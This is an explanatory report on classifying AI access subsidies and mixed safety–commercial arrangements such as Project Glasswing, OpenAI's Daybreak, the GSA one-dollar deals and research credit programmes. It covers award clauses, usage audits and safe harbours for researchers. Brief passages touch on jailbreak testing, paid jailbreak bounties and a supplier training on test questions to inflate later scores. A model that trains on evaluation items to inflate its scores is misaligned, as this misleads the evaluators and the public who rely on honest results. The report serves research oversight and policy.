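Many countries lack the computing, data and trained people to use or regulate AI, and the UN has proposed ways to pay for these resources. Its *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

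The main proposal is a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. Over two to four years, it would help the countries with the least AI capacity build a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, and write a national strategy. Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide spending, and independent experts would assess the projects.

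The UN also suggests that technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. At 0.05%, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. Donor countries could instead issue bonds against their future pledges, as they have done for vaccines, or cancel a poor country's debt if it invests in AI capacity.

Most of this would be development finance, and only part of it could count as safety access. Teaching regulators to assess risks, or giving a university the computing power to test AI systems in local languages, might qualify. A general data centre would not qualify just because a few safety researchers could use it. A government's payment into the fund would probably be official aid if the DAC accepted the fund as an eligible multilateral institution. A company's payment would still be a private contribution.

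#### Contributions in kind

The UN also proposes a service to match companies' offers with countries' needs. Companies could provide computing credits or training at cost or below market rates, but only if countries requested them. In return, the companies would get access to emerging markets and talent.

That exchange makes the help hard to value. If a company supplies $2 million of computing for $500,000 and gets early access to a country's public-sector buyers, the $1.5 million discount is partly a marketing expense. It may still be a good deal for the country, especially if the credits can be spent with several suppliers and officials can still buy elsewhere later. But the record should list what the company receives, even if nobody can price it reliably.

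The published plan would make contributions and decisions public but report spending only in aggregate. An auditor would need separate figures for cash, purchased services and donated services.

#### Where the proposals stand

The UN has finished its report on financing options but does not appear to have set up the fund. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the promise to develop these options, marks the work as completed because the Secretary-General has submitted the report. A table should therefore not list it as a funded programme. In 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for the money. In remarks carried by GDN Online, he recalled calling in February for a $3 billion fund.

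He is asking at a bad time. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January of the UN's "imminent financial collapse", with unpaid contributions at a record level and official aid falling sharply. Contributions in kind may now look more attractive because companies can offer them without waiting for governments to find cash. They would also give the companies more influence over which models and computing services poorer countries learn to use.

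## Classifying arrangements with both safety and commercial purposes

A mixed arrangement is a transaction that serves both a safety purpose and the supplier's commercial interest. For example, a company might supply cheap computing for work on reducing risks from AI in return for a way into new markets. The largest mixed arrangements so far are in cybersecurity, where AI companies give defenders early or cheap access to models they also want to sell.

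An auditor can split a deal with both safety and commercial purposes into parts, and record the purpose, channel and subsidy of each part before choosing a label. A new part starts wherever the price, the kind of recipient or the permitted use changes. Some parts will still serve both purposes. When a company scans its own operating system with a free model, the same prompts protect the public and improve the product, and the accounts give no basis for a split such as 60% safety and 40% business. The auditor should record the whole amount of such a part once, as mixed, and leave it out of both the safety total and the sales total.

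Almost any gift benefits the developer in some way, so "mixed" could easily cover every arrangement. The label is most useful when the documents show a specific commercial return, such as a price charged after the free period, shares in the recipient, or a product the recipient will sell.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had decided not to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

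In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the selection against these criteria.

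The programme has three parts with different prices:

| Part | Purpose | Who pays, supplies and selects | Subsidy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use during the preview, up to $100 million in credits | Finding and fixing software flaws | Anthropic does all three | 100% of an uncertain benchmark | Subsidised safety access, or mixed if the recipient is securing a product it sells |
| Paid use afterwards, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens | The same | The participant pays; Anthropic supplies and selects | None shown | Commercial sale of a restricted model |
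| Cash gifts of $4 million | Helping open-source maintainers respond | Anthropic pays; open-source organisations receive the money | Not applicable | Donation, separate from model access |

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter product page, could lead readers to think that partners paid from the start, because it gives the $25 and $125 prices before mentioning the credits that cover participants throughout the preview. The longer announcement makes clear that these prices apply after the preview.

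The Linux Foundation, which was also a launch partner, passed $2.5 million of the cash to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on the security of open-source software. Another $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. The cash equals only 4% of the credit commitment, but its value is certain.

#### Does securing software count as safety?

Most Glasswing partners are looking for faults in browsers, operating systems and banking software, not studying AI. The argument for counting this as safety work is that models like Mythos make such faults much easier for attackers to find, so fixing them first reduces a risk that AI has made worse. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

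The objection is that counting this work could bring in nearly all cybersecurity, since banks have always had to fix their software and any attacker may now use AI. A reasonable compromise is to count the work if the programme documents connect it to attacks that AI makes easier, and to report it separately from research on the models themselves. This would include Glasswing but exclude a bank's routine software maintenance.

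Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the programme. It wants customers to eventually use models of this class at scale, for many purposes besides security, and the preview lets important customers learn how. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer participants the model through their own cloud services, so three of the launch partners both receive the model and help sell it. However, Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, at least for a while, and the lost revenue makes it less likely that the programme was only advertising.

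#### A large company and a volunteer

A large technology company and a volunteer software maintainer might use the same free model to look for the same kind of fault. The company scans the operating system it sells, while the volunteer scans a small piece of open-source software that thousands of companies use without paying.

The company has a security budget and would probably have paid for the model if Anthropic had offered to sell it. It will also have a safer product to sell, and it is a likely customer when the credits run out. The safety aim is at least "significant", but it is hard to show it was "principal", because Anthropic had good business reasons to give this company a free trial. The auditor should label the company's use mixed. The use is still important, because a fault in a major operating system could harm far more people than one in the volunteer's software.

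The volunteer has no budget and is unlikely to become a large customer. Anthropic would have had little reason to give him access without the safety aim, so safety can fairly be called the principal purpose, and his use counts as subsidised safety access. Anthropic tells maintainers to apply through another programme, Claude for Open Source, so the auditor should check which programme supplied the credits before adding them to Glasswing's total.

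Free access may be worth less to the volunteer than its price. Anthropic says the main difficulty is now checking, disclosing and fixing the faults that these models find. If the model reports 40 possible faults and each takes three hours to check and repair, the volunteer has 120 hours of unpaid work, while the large company can give the same list to its security team. A small cash grant could be worth more to him than another $10,000 of credits.

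This also limits what Anthropic's published results can show. By June, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Finding these flaws makes people safer only after someone repairs the software and users install the repair.

#### What is $100 million of credit worth?

At $25 per million input tokens, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens. In June Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The same 4 trillion input tokens then cost $40 million. The percentage saving is the same for any mix of input and output tokens, because both prices fell by 60%.

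The price has since fallen again. Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40, according to CloudZero (2026), which sells software for tracking cloud costs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the generally available model released alongside Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input and output | Cost of the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | $25 and $125 | $100 million |
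| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | $10 and $50 | $40 million |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 and $40 | $32 million |

These cuts don't show that Anthropic exaggerated in April, because the value of tokens depends on when someone uses them. A participant who found a serious fault that month could not have waited for the cheaper model. But $25 was always weak evidence of a market price, because Anthropic chose it for a model that the public could not buy, and partners owed it only after the free period. Some of them may never have paid it, since the successor arrived two months after the launch.

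The larger gap in the record is how much credit the partners used. Anthropic committed "up to" $100 million but does not appear to have published the amount used. It's also unclear whether partners could spend leftover credit on Mythos 5. If they could, each remaining dollar bought two and a half times as many tokens. An auditor should write "up to $100 million committed, use unknown" and ask Anthropic for monthly use by model.

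Even full use of the credits might have cost Anthropic far less than $100 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the credits would cost $15 million to honour. This is a rough guide, because Mythos Preview may have been unusually expensive to run.

From October, Glasswing members were due to move to Specialized Access, one of three tiers in an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The programme also includes ordinary commercial models such as Opus 5.5, with filters that block fewer security requests.

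### OpenAI's cyber access

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it described in April 2026, gives cyber defenders more capable models as they pass stricter checks. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) committed $10 million in API credits through a separate grant programme. The first recipients included Socket and Semgrep, which work on the security of software components, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Nvidia and other large companies joined Trusted Access, but OpenAI did not list them among the recipients of credits. Being listed as a participant in Trusted Access is therefore not evidence that a company received a subsidy.

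The American and British government testing bodies also received access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Because this access was for testing the model, it should be recorded separately from access for securing software.

Daybreak, which OpenAI launched later in the year, has two levels. Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's main models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then announced the $1 billion commitment to defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

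| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Secure the world's most critical software | Protect essential services |
| Main test for support | How much harm an attack on the organisation could do | What the organisation protects and how few resources it has |
| Model | Mythos Preview, then its successors | Main models in Blue, specialised ones in Red |
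| Price | Free during the preview, then $25 and $125 per million tokens | "Subsidised"; OpenAI gives no rate |
| Commitment | Up to $100 million in credits, plus $4 million in cash | $1 billion |
| Period | The research preview | Target of six months from September 2026 |

OpenAI's selection rule makes it more likely that the subsidy funds work that would not otherwise happen, because a small water company is less able to pay for it than Apple or JPMorganChase. Anthropic's rule directs help to where a fault would do the most damage. A funder might prefer either, but the auditor should expect more mixed arrangements under Anthropic's rule, since the organisations with the most important software are often rich companies.

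It is still partly unclear who is eligible under OpenAI's rule. The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not defined which independent projects qualify. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, does not guarantee eligibility, funding or a timetable. A maintainer who has only applied has received nothing yet, so a record of support should not include her.

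#### One billion dollars of what?

OpenAI says in one part of its announcement that the $1 billion covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it covers subsidised access alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes it as credit towards OpenAI's own products, accompanied by training and support. An auditor would need to ask whether OpenAI counts its trainers' hours towards the $1 billion.

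"Subsidised" also doesn't specify how much recipients pay, so a headline would look the same whether access was discounted or free. If OpenAI supplies access with a list value of $1 billion, the discount is $500 million if recipients pay half and the full $1 billion if they pay nothing.

The six-month target makes the commitment easier to check than most. Divided equally among the 2,000 organisations already approved for Daybreak, the credit comes to $500,000 each. That is a lot for a small utility with two technicians to use by March 2027. If large security companies use most of the credit instead, the average recipient won't be the kind of defender OpenAI said it would help.

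Government bodies can also get Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price under a separate purchasing deal, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. The same discount applies to ordinary ChatGPT use, so it doesn't depend on doing security work. For a city's water department, half price is therefore the normal price. If OpenAI gives the department free access that would cost $100,000 at the standard rate, the safety subsidy is $50,000, because the city could have had the other $50,000 off anyway.

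OpenAI's partners also sell more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models. A hospital that buys one of these at the normal price is an ordinary customer, even though the product protects patients.

### One-dollar AI for American agencies

The half-price deal replaced a much cheaper one. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US federal government, began announcing AI offers at nominal prices under its OneGov programme. OpenAI supplied ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic then offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47 per agency.

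The discount was almost total. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 per user per year for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.91 million a year. Judged only by the size of the subsidy, these deals look more generous than almost any safety programme.

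An arrangement's purpose determines its classification. OpenAI said in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) that it wanted public servants to spend less time on paperwork and to help shape how AI is used. Anthropic said it was removing barriers to government AI adoption. These are public purposes, and they may be sincere, but neither is about studying or reducing risks from AI, so the deals score "not targeted" for safety whether the companies were being generous or looking for customers.

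A government safety institute that tests models with its discounted tokens gets no safety subsidy, because it pays the same price as other government offices.

#### What happened at renewal

| Supplier | First price | Price listed in November 2026 | Lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
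| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |

The current prices come from GSA's *Buy SI*, which also lists xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency and Perplexity at $0.25, both until March 2027. It is unclear what unit Anthropic's first price applied to. GSA (2025) announced a nominal fee of $1, while FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* describes $1 per user. For 10,000 users, the total would be either $1 or $10,000. This barely changes the subsidy rate but would matter when reconciling invoices.

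OpenAI's new deal began on 1 October. It has no minimum order or spending commitment, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that OpenAI also dropped its monthly fee of $15 per user. With the deal's 50% discount, an agency whose tokens would cost $2 million at list price pays $1 million, whereas a year earlier it could have paid $1 for ChatGPT Enterprise.

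The new bills are also harder to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* cites analyst firm Gartner's warning that suppliers are not open about how they calculate token use. A few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

#### Were the suppliers buying customers?

In a paper discussed in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the main burden of such deals is undoing months of dependence when the promotion ends. Employees may be technically free to change products but unwilling to lose their saved projects and habits. She warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal.

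Several terms of the offers suggest they were meant to win customers. Google's reseller, Carahsoft, told agencies that they must renew at a per-user price after the promotion. Khalsa (2026), in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, adds that Google's offer included free help setting up secure environments on its cloud service, which an agency could then use for other work. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, which is also the usual reason for a free trial.

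Anthropic said its new agreement could save the government $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. If the whole saving comes from the 40% discount, the government would be paying $1.5 billion for tokens with a list price of $2.5 billion. The prospect of sales on that scale gives a supplier a strong commercial reason to give away a year of access. Anthropic also reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had grown about eightfold since February.

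The renewals don't fit the most pessimistic version of Tillipman's argument, though. OpenAI and Anthropic did not return to full price, and agencies can stop buying without breaking a spending commitment, so GSA evidently kept some bargaining power. It is hard to say how much, because a private buyer of the same size might have got a similar discount, and the deals don't reduce employees' reluctance to switch.

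Agencies can lose access for political reasons too. GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing schedule in February 2026, after President Trump directed agencies to stop using the company's technology. It restored Anthropic after a court issued a preliminary injunction in March (GSA, 2026). An agency that relied entirely on Claude would have had to find a replacement quickly, whatever the price.

On balance, customer acquisition explains the terms of these offers better than public service does. The first offers were short, covered whole workforces and led to paid use. The companies may also have wanted to improve government, and the training they provided probably helped. An auditor does not have to determine their motives, because general office software is not safety access under either explanation.

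Official savings figures need similar care. In September GSA (2026) credited the AI deals with about $1.4 billion of savings and said they had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice the earlier $191 price of ChatGPT. The figure could cover several products per person, but it should not go into a table of assistance unless GSA shows which prices it used. Savings on software that employees don't use are also worth little.

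### Start-up credits and academic seats

Start-up credits are usually sales offers, but they are harder to classify when the start-up works on safety or gives something in return. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Invests $2M API Credits in YC* (2026), citing a social media post by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reports that OpenAI offered $2 million in API credits in exchange for shares to every company in the current group at Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies.

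This is an investment in the form of credits, and the shares are part of the price. Suppose comparable buyers would pay $1.6 million for the same use and the shares are worth $1.5 million. The subsidy is then $100,000, or 6.25%, even though the company paid no cash. A company that builds a tool for detecting deception in AI models may have a safety purpose, but OpenAI offered every company the same terms. The auditor should record an investment in a safety company, plus a subsidy if the shares were clearly worth less than the credits.

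An academic seat is an account for one named researcher or student, usually for a chat application. Suppliers give seats to large groups of academics, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for scientists, without requiring them to work on a particular subject. Suppliers may gain customers later, because people who learn on one product tend to ask for it in their next job. The access can also be very useful to researchers who could not otherwise afford it.

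If an alignment researcher gets one of these seats, the programme is still "not targeted", because she would have received the seat even if she studied birds. She can list it among the resources for her project, but the supplier should not count it as a contribution to safety. If the supplier instead reserves 50 seats for safety researchers and selects them for that work, those seats count as safety access, provided they cost less than the normal academic price.

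### Where classifiers would disagree

| Arrangement | One reasonable answer | Another reasonable answer | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Mythos Preview for a large company's own product | Mixed, because its faults endanger the public | A free trial for a customer that can pay | Anthropic's reasons for selecting the company, and any sales terms agreed at the same time |
| Free Mythos Preview for a volunteer maintainer | Subsidised safety access | Support for ordinary software maintenance | A written rule on whether defence against AI-assisted attacks counts as safety |
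| Glasswing's credit commitment | $100 million | $40 million or less | Tokens used each month, by model |
| OpenAI credits for a security company | Subsidised safety access | Business support | Whether the company repairs public software free or uses the credits to serve paying clients |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion of subsidy | A smaller subsidy, because recipients pay part or training is included | The prices that recipients pay, and what OpenAI counts towards the total |
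| Half-price Daybreak Blue for a city | A safety subsidy of 50% | An ordinary government discount | Whether the city gets the same discount for other work; for ChatGPT, it does |
| ChatGPT for $1 per agency | Public service | Customer acquisition | OpenAI's internal sales plans, though neither answer makes it safety access |
| API credits in exchange for shares in a safety start-up | Investment | Partly a subsidy | An independent valuation of the shares on the date of the deal |
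| A free academic seat for an alignment researcher | Safety access | A general academic offer | Whether the supplier selected her because of her safety work |

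## Writing the terms and checking how access is used

Many disputes over mixed arrangements depend on facts that only the supplier and the recipient know, such as how many tokens a group used and what it sent to the model. A funder can add clauses to the award agreement that require them to keep and share this information. Each clause also burdens the researcher, usually by taking her time, reducing her privacy or limiting her freedom to change her plans.

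### The clauses

#### Permitted purpose

The funder can limit access to one named project or allow safety research in general. Naming the project makes it easier to stop credits from being used to build a product, but a researcher who notices something unexpected may need permission to follow it up. A reasonable compromise is to name the risk being studied and the main experiments, allow closely related work if the researcher reports it, and ban product development and paid client work.

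The grant terms that the University of Bristol publishes for Isambard-AI ban commercial use and require the university to make every reasonable effort to ensure that users do not carry out research for private or commercial gain. These terms are hard to reconcile with UKRI's later call, which offered businesses time on the same machine to develop products. The government may have changed the terms since, so an auditor should ask for the version in force.

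A purpose clause does not override the supplier's usage policy. If a project needs prompts that the policy prohibits, such as jailbreaks, the agreement should name the account and the kinds of prompt the supplier will allow.

#### Users

Limiting access to named people stops a recipient from lending it to a friend's company, but it causes delays whenever a student joins. The lead researcher could instead add members of her own group by notifying the supplier, and give each one a separate key, the code that identifies who is using the API. If one key leaks, she can cancel it without stopping everyone else's work.

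The agreement should also state whether the university has approved the work. The August rules for Anthropic's AI for Science programme require applicants to confirm that they have every consent they need from their employer (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher whose university takes months to review AI tools could easily sign this before the review is finished.

#### Duration

A fixed end date prevents recipients from hoarding credits and lets the supplier plan its capacity. But researchers lose time if their institutions are slow to hire or to complete ethics reviews. Starting the access period at first use solves this, provided researchers must begin by a set date.

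Researchers can also be wrong about when their credits end. In *Researcher Access Program API Grant Expired in 6 month?*, forum user powenlo1991 reported that a $5,000 OpenAI grant from July 2024 appeared to have expired mid-project, after about six months instead of twelve. This is one unverified complaint, and the cause is unclear. If the award letter had stated an expiry date, both sides could at least have checked it.

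Access can end early for reasons outside the supplier's control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. An agreement should state whether the researcher gets a different model, more time or nothing if this happens.

#### Transfer and resale

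A recipient who could sell $1,000 of free credits for $600 could spend the cash on anything, and the buyer would save $400. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* forbid this by making credits non-transferable and giving them no cash value. In a separate programme for open-source software maintainers, OpenAI also forbids recipients to sell, assign, sublicense, exchange or share their benefits.

A ban on transferring credits also restricts honest groups. A team that finishes early cannot pass $400 of unused credits to the laboratory next door, even for the same kind of work. The agreement could allow transfers to another safety project if the supplier approves in writing and the new recipient accepts the same terms.

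These bans show that OpenAI considered resale possible, but not that any recipient has done it. How often people resell or divert safety credits is unclear, and public reports would rarely reveal it, because most programmes publish nothing about use. Recipients can also divert credits without selling them, as when a professor runs her consultancy's prompts through the university account.

#### Publication

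The agreement can let the researcher publish without consulting the supplier, give the supplier time to comment first, or require the supplier's approval. Requiring approval can keep a working attack or a trade secret out of print, but it also lets the supplier suppress an embarrassing result. A comment period of, say, 30 days gives the supplier time to fix a fault. The agreement should limit the supplier's objections to confidential information and dangerous detail, and let the researcher publish when the period ends.

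The publication rules may be in a different document from the award letter. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for instance, incorporate its sharing and publication policy by reference, so a researcher has to read both the terms and the policy.

A supplier can influence what people publish even without a formal veto. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that researchers who use both a company's API and data scraped from its public pages may hesitate to publish the scraped data for fear of losing API access. The same worry could affect anyone with a renewable credit award.

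Anthropic's science rules also let the company use recipients' names, photographs and voices in advertising, worldwide and forever, without paying them. A biologist may not mind, but a safety researcher who is about to criticise Claude would do well to ask Anthropic to remove that clause.

#### Supplier access to logs

Logs record what a user sent to a model and what the model returned. A supplier that can read them can stop someone who is using a research account to plan a real attack, but it can also see a researcher's unpublished tests. The usual compromise is to let the supplier's automatic filters run, have people read logs only for suspected violations, and keep the logs away from the teams whose model the researcher is testing.

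The agreement should cover interviews as well as prompts. Under the science rules, recipients take part in surveys and interviews run with Anthropic's tools, and Anthropic may keep and study the transcripts. A similar clause in a safety award could require a researcher to explain her method to the company before she has finished using it.

#### Suspension and appeal

A supplier needs to be able to stop a dangerous experiment immediately. If it can also stop any experiment without giving a reason, a false alarm could end a long study. The science rules are relatively strict on recipients. Anthropic can cancel or suspend the programme at its sole discretion, recipients agree not to bring claims over this, and the rules cap Anthropic's liability at the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less.

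A better clause for safety work would allow immediate suspension only for a serious danger, and otherwise require notice. It would give the researcher a written reason within a few working days and an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The award period would pause in the meantime, and she could still download her data.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies developer credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. A good appeal clause reduces that weakness but does not remove it.

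#### Price after the award

Suppose a group uses $2,000 of free tokens a month and its award ends halfway through a two-year study. The supplier could promise to charge the list price, promise to continue the discount for a time, or promise nothing. A price guarantee prevents the supplier from attracting the group with free access and then charging it more than other customers.

A fixed price can become a disadvantage if public prices fall, though. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5 did, so a group locked into the older price would have paid more than the public. The agreement should set the researcher's price at the lower of the agreed price and the current price, with no duty to buy. It should also require the account to stop when the credits run out, unless someone has authorised further spending.

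### Lavinda's study of what programmes leave out

Few public programmes specify all of this. Lavinda began with 15 routes through which academics or nonprofits can get AI access, and recorded their public terms on 19 September 2026. To be included, a route had to offer frontier models or computing suitable for AI, name academic or nonprofit researchers, publish its terms, and either accept applications or announce a future round.

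Ten routes qualified. Frontier developers ran six, universities or a consortium ran three, and a public agency ran one. Lavinda excluded the general research credits from Google Cloud and Amazon because their pages did not explicitly mention AI. Another three routes had closed to applications, including the British cloud computing pilot run by the Hartree Centre.

Lavinda then scored each programme on ten features, including eligibility, duration, responsibility for users and any reported measure of success. She tested the scoring guide on three programmes and finalised it before the full exercise. The same saved documents were scored in two separate AI-assisted passes, each without access to the other's answers.

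| Feature | First pass | Second pass | Agreement beyond chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration not stated | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.000 |
| No measure of use or outcomes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.492 |
| Responsibility for use not stated | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.355 |
| No clear path from award to use | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.275 |
| Number of eligibility conditions, all programmes | 54 | 37 | 0.231 |

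The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two scorers would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the passes agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On the path from award to use, the passes agreed for five programmes, so pₒ = 0.50. Given how often each pass used each category, chance would produce about 31% agreement, so κ = (0.50 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.275. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

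The finding on duration is therefore solid, but the finding on the path to use is weak. The figure of eight or nine programmes combines confirmed, possible and unclear problems. Only one programme received a definite "yes", and only in the first pass. Both passes reached a total of seven for missing measures of use, but they categorised three programmes differently. Both passes used AI models, so they may have shared mistakes that kappa cannot detect.

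Across all ten programmes, both passes found just three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, though Lavinda had expected many. The main gaps came after the award, when somebody had to approve the tool, add the students and take responsibility for them.

#### The university case

Her second study followed her own award, the 25-seat workspace that her university had not cleared after 18 days. She told the university that supervised students would work only with public or unrestricted scientific material, and asked whether this complied with its policy and what approval it needed. During those 18 days nobody asked her for documents or told her who would decide, and the university had still not replied when she published.

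This case shows that an award can stall, but not how often. The applicant chose the case, took part in it and wrote the account. She reports the date of her request, but the saved screenshots do not show it. The university's silence does not show that it refused, since staff may have been reviewing the request without telling her. The programme documents come mainly from the United States, and a supplier may collect measures that it does not publish.

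Lavinda proposes that programmes record the share of awards that reach first use, how long this takes, and whether the university has cleared the work. Programmes would also check whether the work was still active after a fixed period, such as 90 days, and name who is responsible for added users and data limits. This information is easy to collect, and the first two items need little more than an account's start date. However, none of it shows whether the work is about safety, so a shopping assistant that ran for 90 days would still count as a success.

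### What usage records show

An API bill can show how many tokens a group used, when it used them, and on which model. A computing centre can record chip-hours and the number of chips in each job. These records are good evidence of volume, so they can reveal an unused award or a claim that exceeds actual use.

A supplier that bills fine-tuning separately knows when a customer is training a model rather than running one. A provider that rents out chips may have to infer this from how they are used. Training often keeps many chips busy together for hours, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users. The inference can be wrong, because large batch tests can look much like training to the provider.

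Neither kind of record proves a safety purpose. Training a small monitor to catch deception can use the same chips for the same number of hours as training a sales assistant. Steady traffic that peaks during office hours may suggest customers are using a live product, but it could also come from a laboratory whose staff work those hours. An auditor should treat an unusual pattern as a reason to ask questions.

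#### Milestone reports

A milestone report takes little work, and it lets the recipient explain why usage differs from the plan. Its weakness is that the recipient writes it, so it is more useful if it includes details the auditor can compare with the bill, such as the tests completed, the model version and the tokens each test used.

The Isambard-AI grant terms show what a stricter public funder can require. The funder may ask for a report within three months of the end of the grant, and will not consider another application from the grant holder while that report is overdue. The funder may also inspect financial records, demand an independently examined statement of account, and request information on results for up to seven years afterwards.

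However, these duties cover only the University of Bristol's work installing and running the machine. The terms expressly exclude the separate research projects that use it, so an auditor who wants to check whether a group's experiment served its stated purpose needs rights under that group's own agreement.

#### Sampled audits

A reviewer can read a random sample of prompts or jobs instead of all of them. If a share p of them is unrelated to the project, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 60 includes at least one 95% of the time if p is 5%, but only 45% of the time if p is 1%. The reviewer would need a sample of about 300 to reach 95% when p is 1%.

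This assumes that she can recognise an unrelated request, which may take some expertise. Prompts for safety research can look strange or criminal, and a question about refund policies might be part of a legitimate test of customer-service chatbots.

An independent reviewer should choose the sample of requests to check, because the recipient could leave out the awkward ones. The supplier can provide a list of request numbers, times and token counts without the text of the requests. The reviewer picks from the list, and the recipient shows the reviewer the matching prompts. The token counts make it harder to substitute different text. This takes some organising and is probably excessive for a $1,000 award, but sensible for one of $500,000.

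#### Published outputs

A paper, dataset or working test is better evidence than a report that useful work took place. But it may arrive a year after the award ends, and some good projects find nothing or produce results too dangerous to publish. A paper can also cover only a small part of the access. If it describes 50,000 prompts and the account sent 400,000, the rest may have been failed pilots or unrelated work.

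#### When the supplier is the subject of the study

Monitoring is harder when the company that checks the logs also makes the model under study. If it sees a test early, it could correct the model's answers to that test before publication. Users might be safer, but other researchers could no longer reproduce the finding, and the underlying fault could remain. The company could also train on the test questions, which would inflate later scores, or prepare a public rebuttal before the researchers have finished.

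A researcher cannot hide her prompts entirely from a company whose servers process them, but the agreement can require that milestone reports and audit samples go to the funder or an independent reviewer, and that the supplier receive only totals. The researcher should save the model version, date and full reply for every test so that, if the model's behaviour later changes, she can show what happened.

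### Legal protection for good-faith researchers

An award agreement covers only its recipients, whereas a safe harbour is a company's broader promise not to punish researchers who look for faults responsibly. In *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed two kinds. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, for example under American computer-misuse law. A technical one would protect vetted researchers from account suspensions and limits on how fast they can send requests.

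Their review of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for it. Klyman and colleagues address the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. They say outside reviewers could check applicants in advance or examine a suspension afterwards, and that anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would get no protection.

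*Frontier AI Auditing* sets similar conditions and adds that developers can make the same promises by contract without waiting for legislation. That makes it practical for a funder to ask for a safe harbour as part of an award.

#### What companies have adopted

By early 2025, OpenAI had extended its legal protection to research on "model issues" and, in limited cases, to academic safety research. Cohere allowed stress tests and attacks on its API, without an explicit legal promise. Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks.

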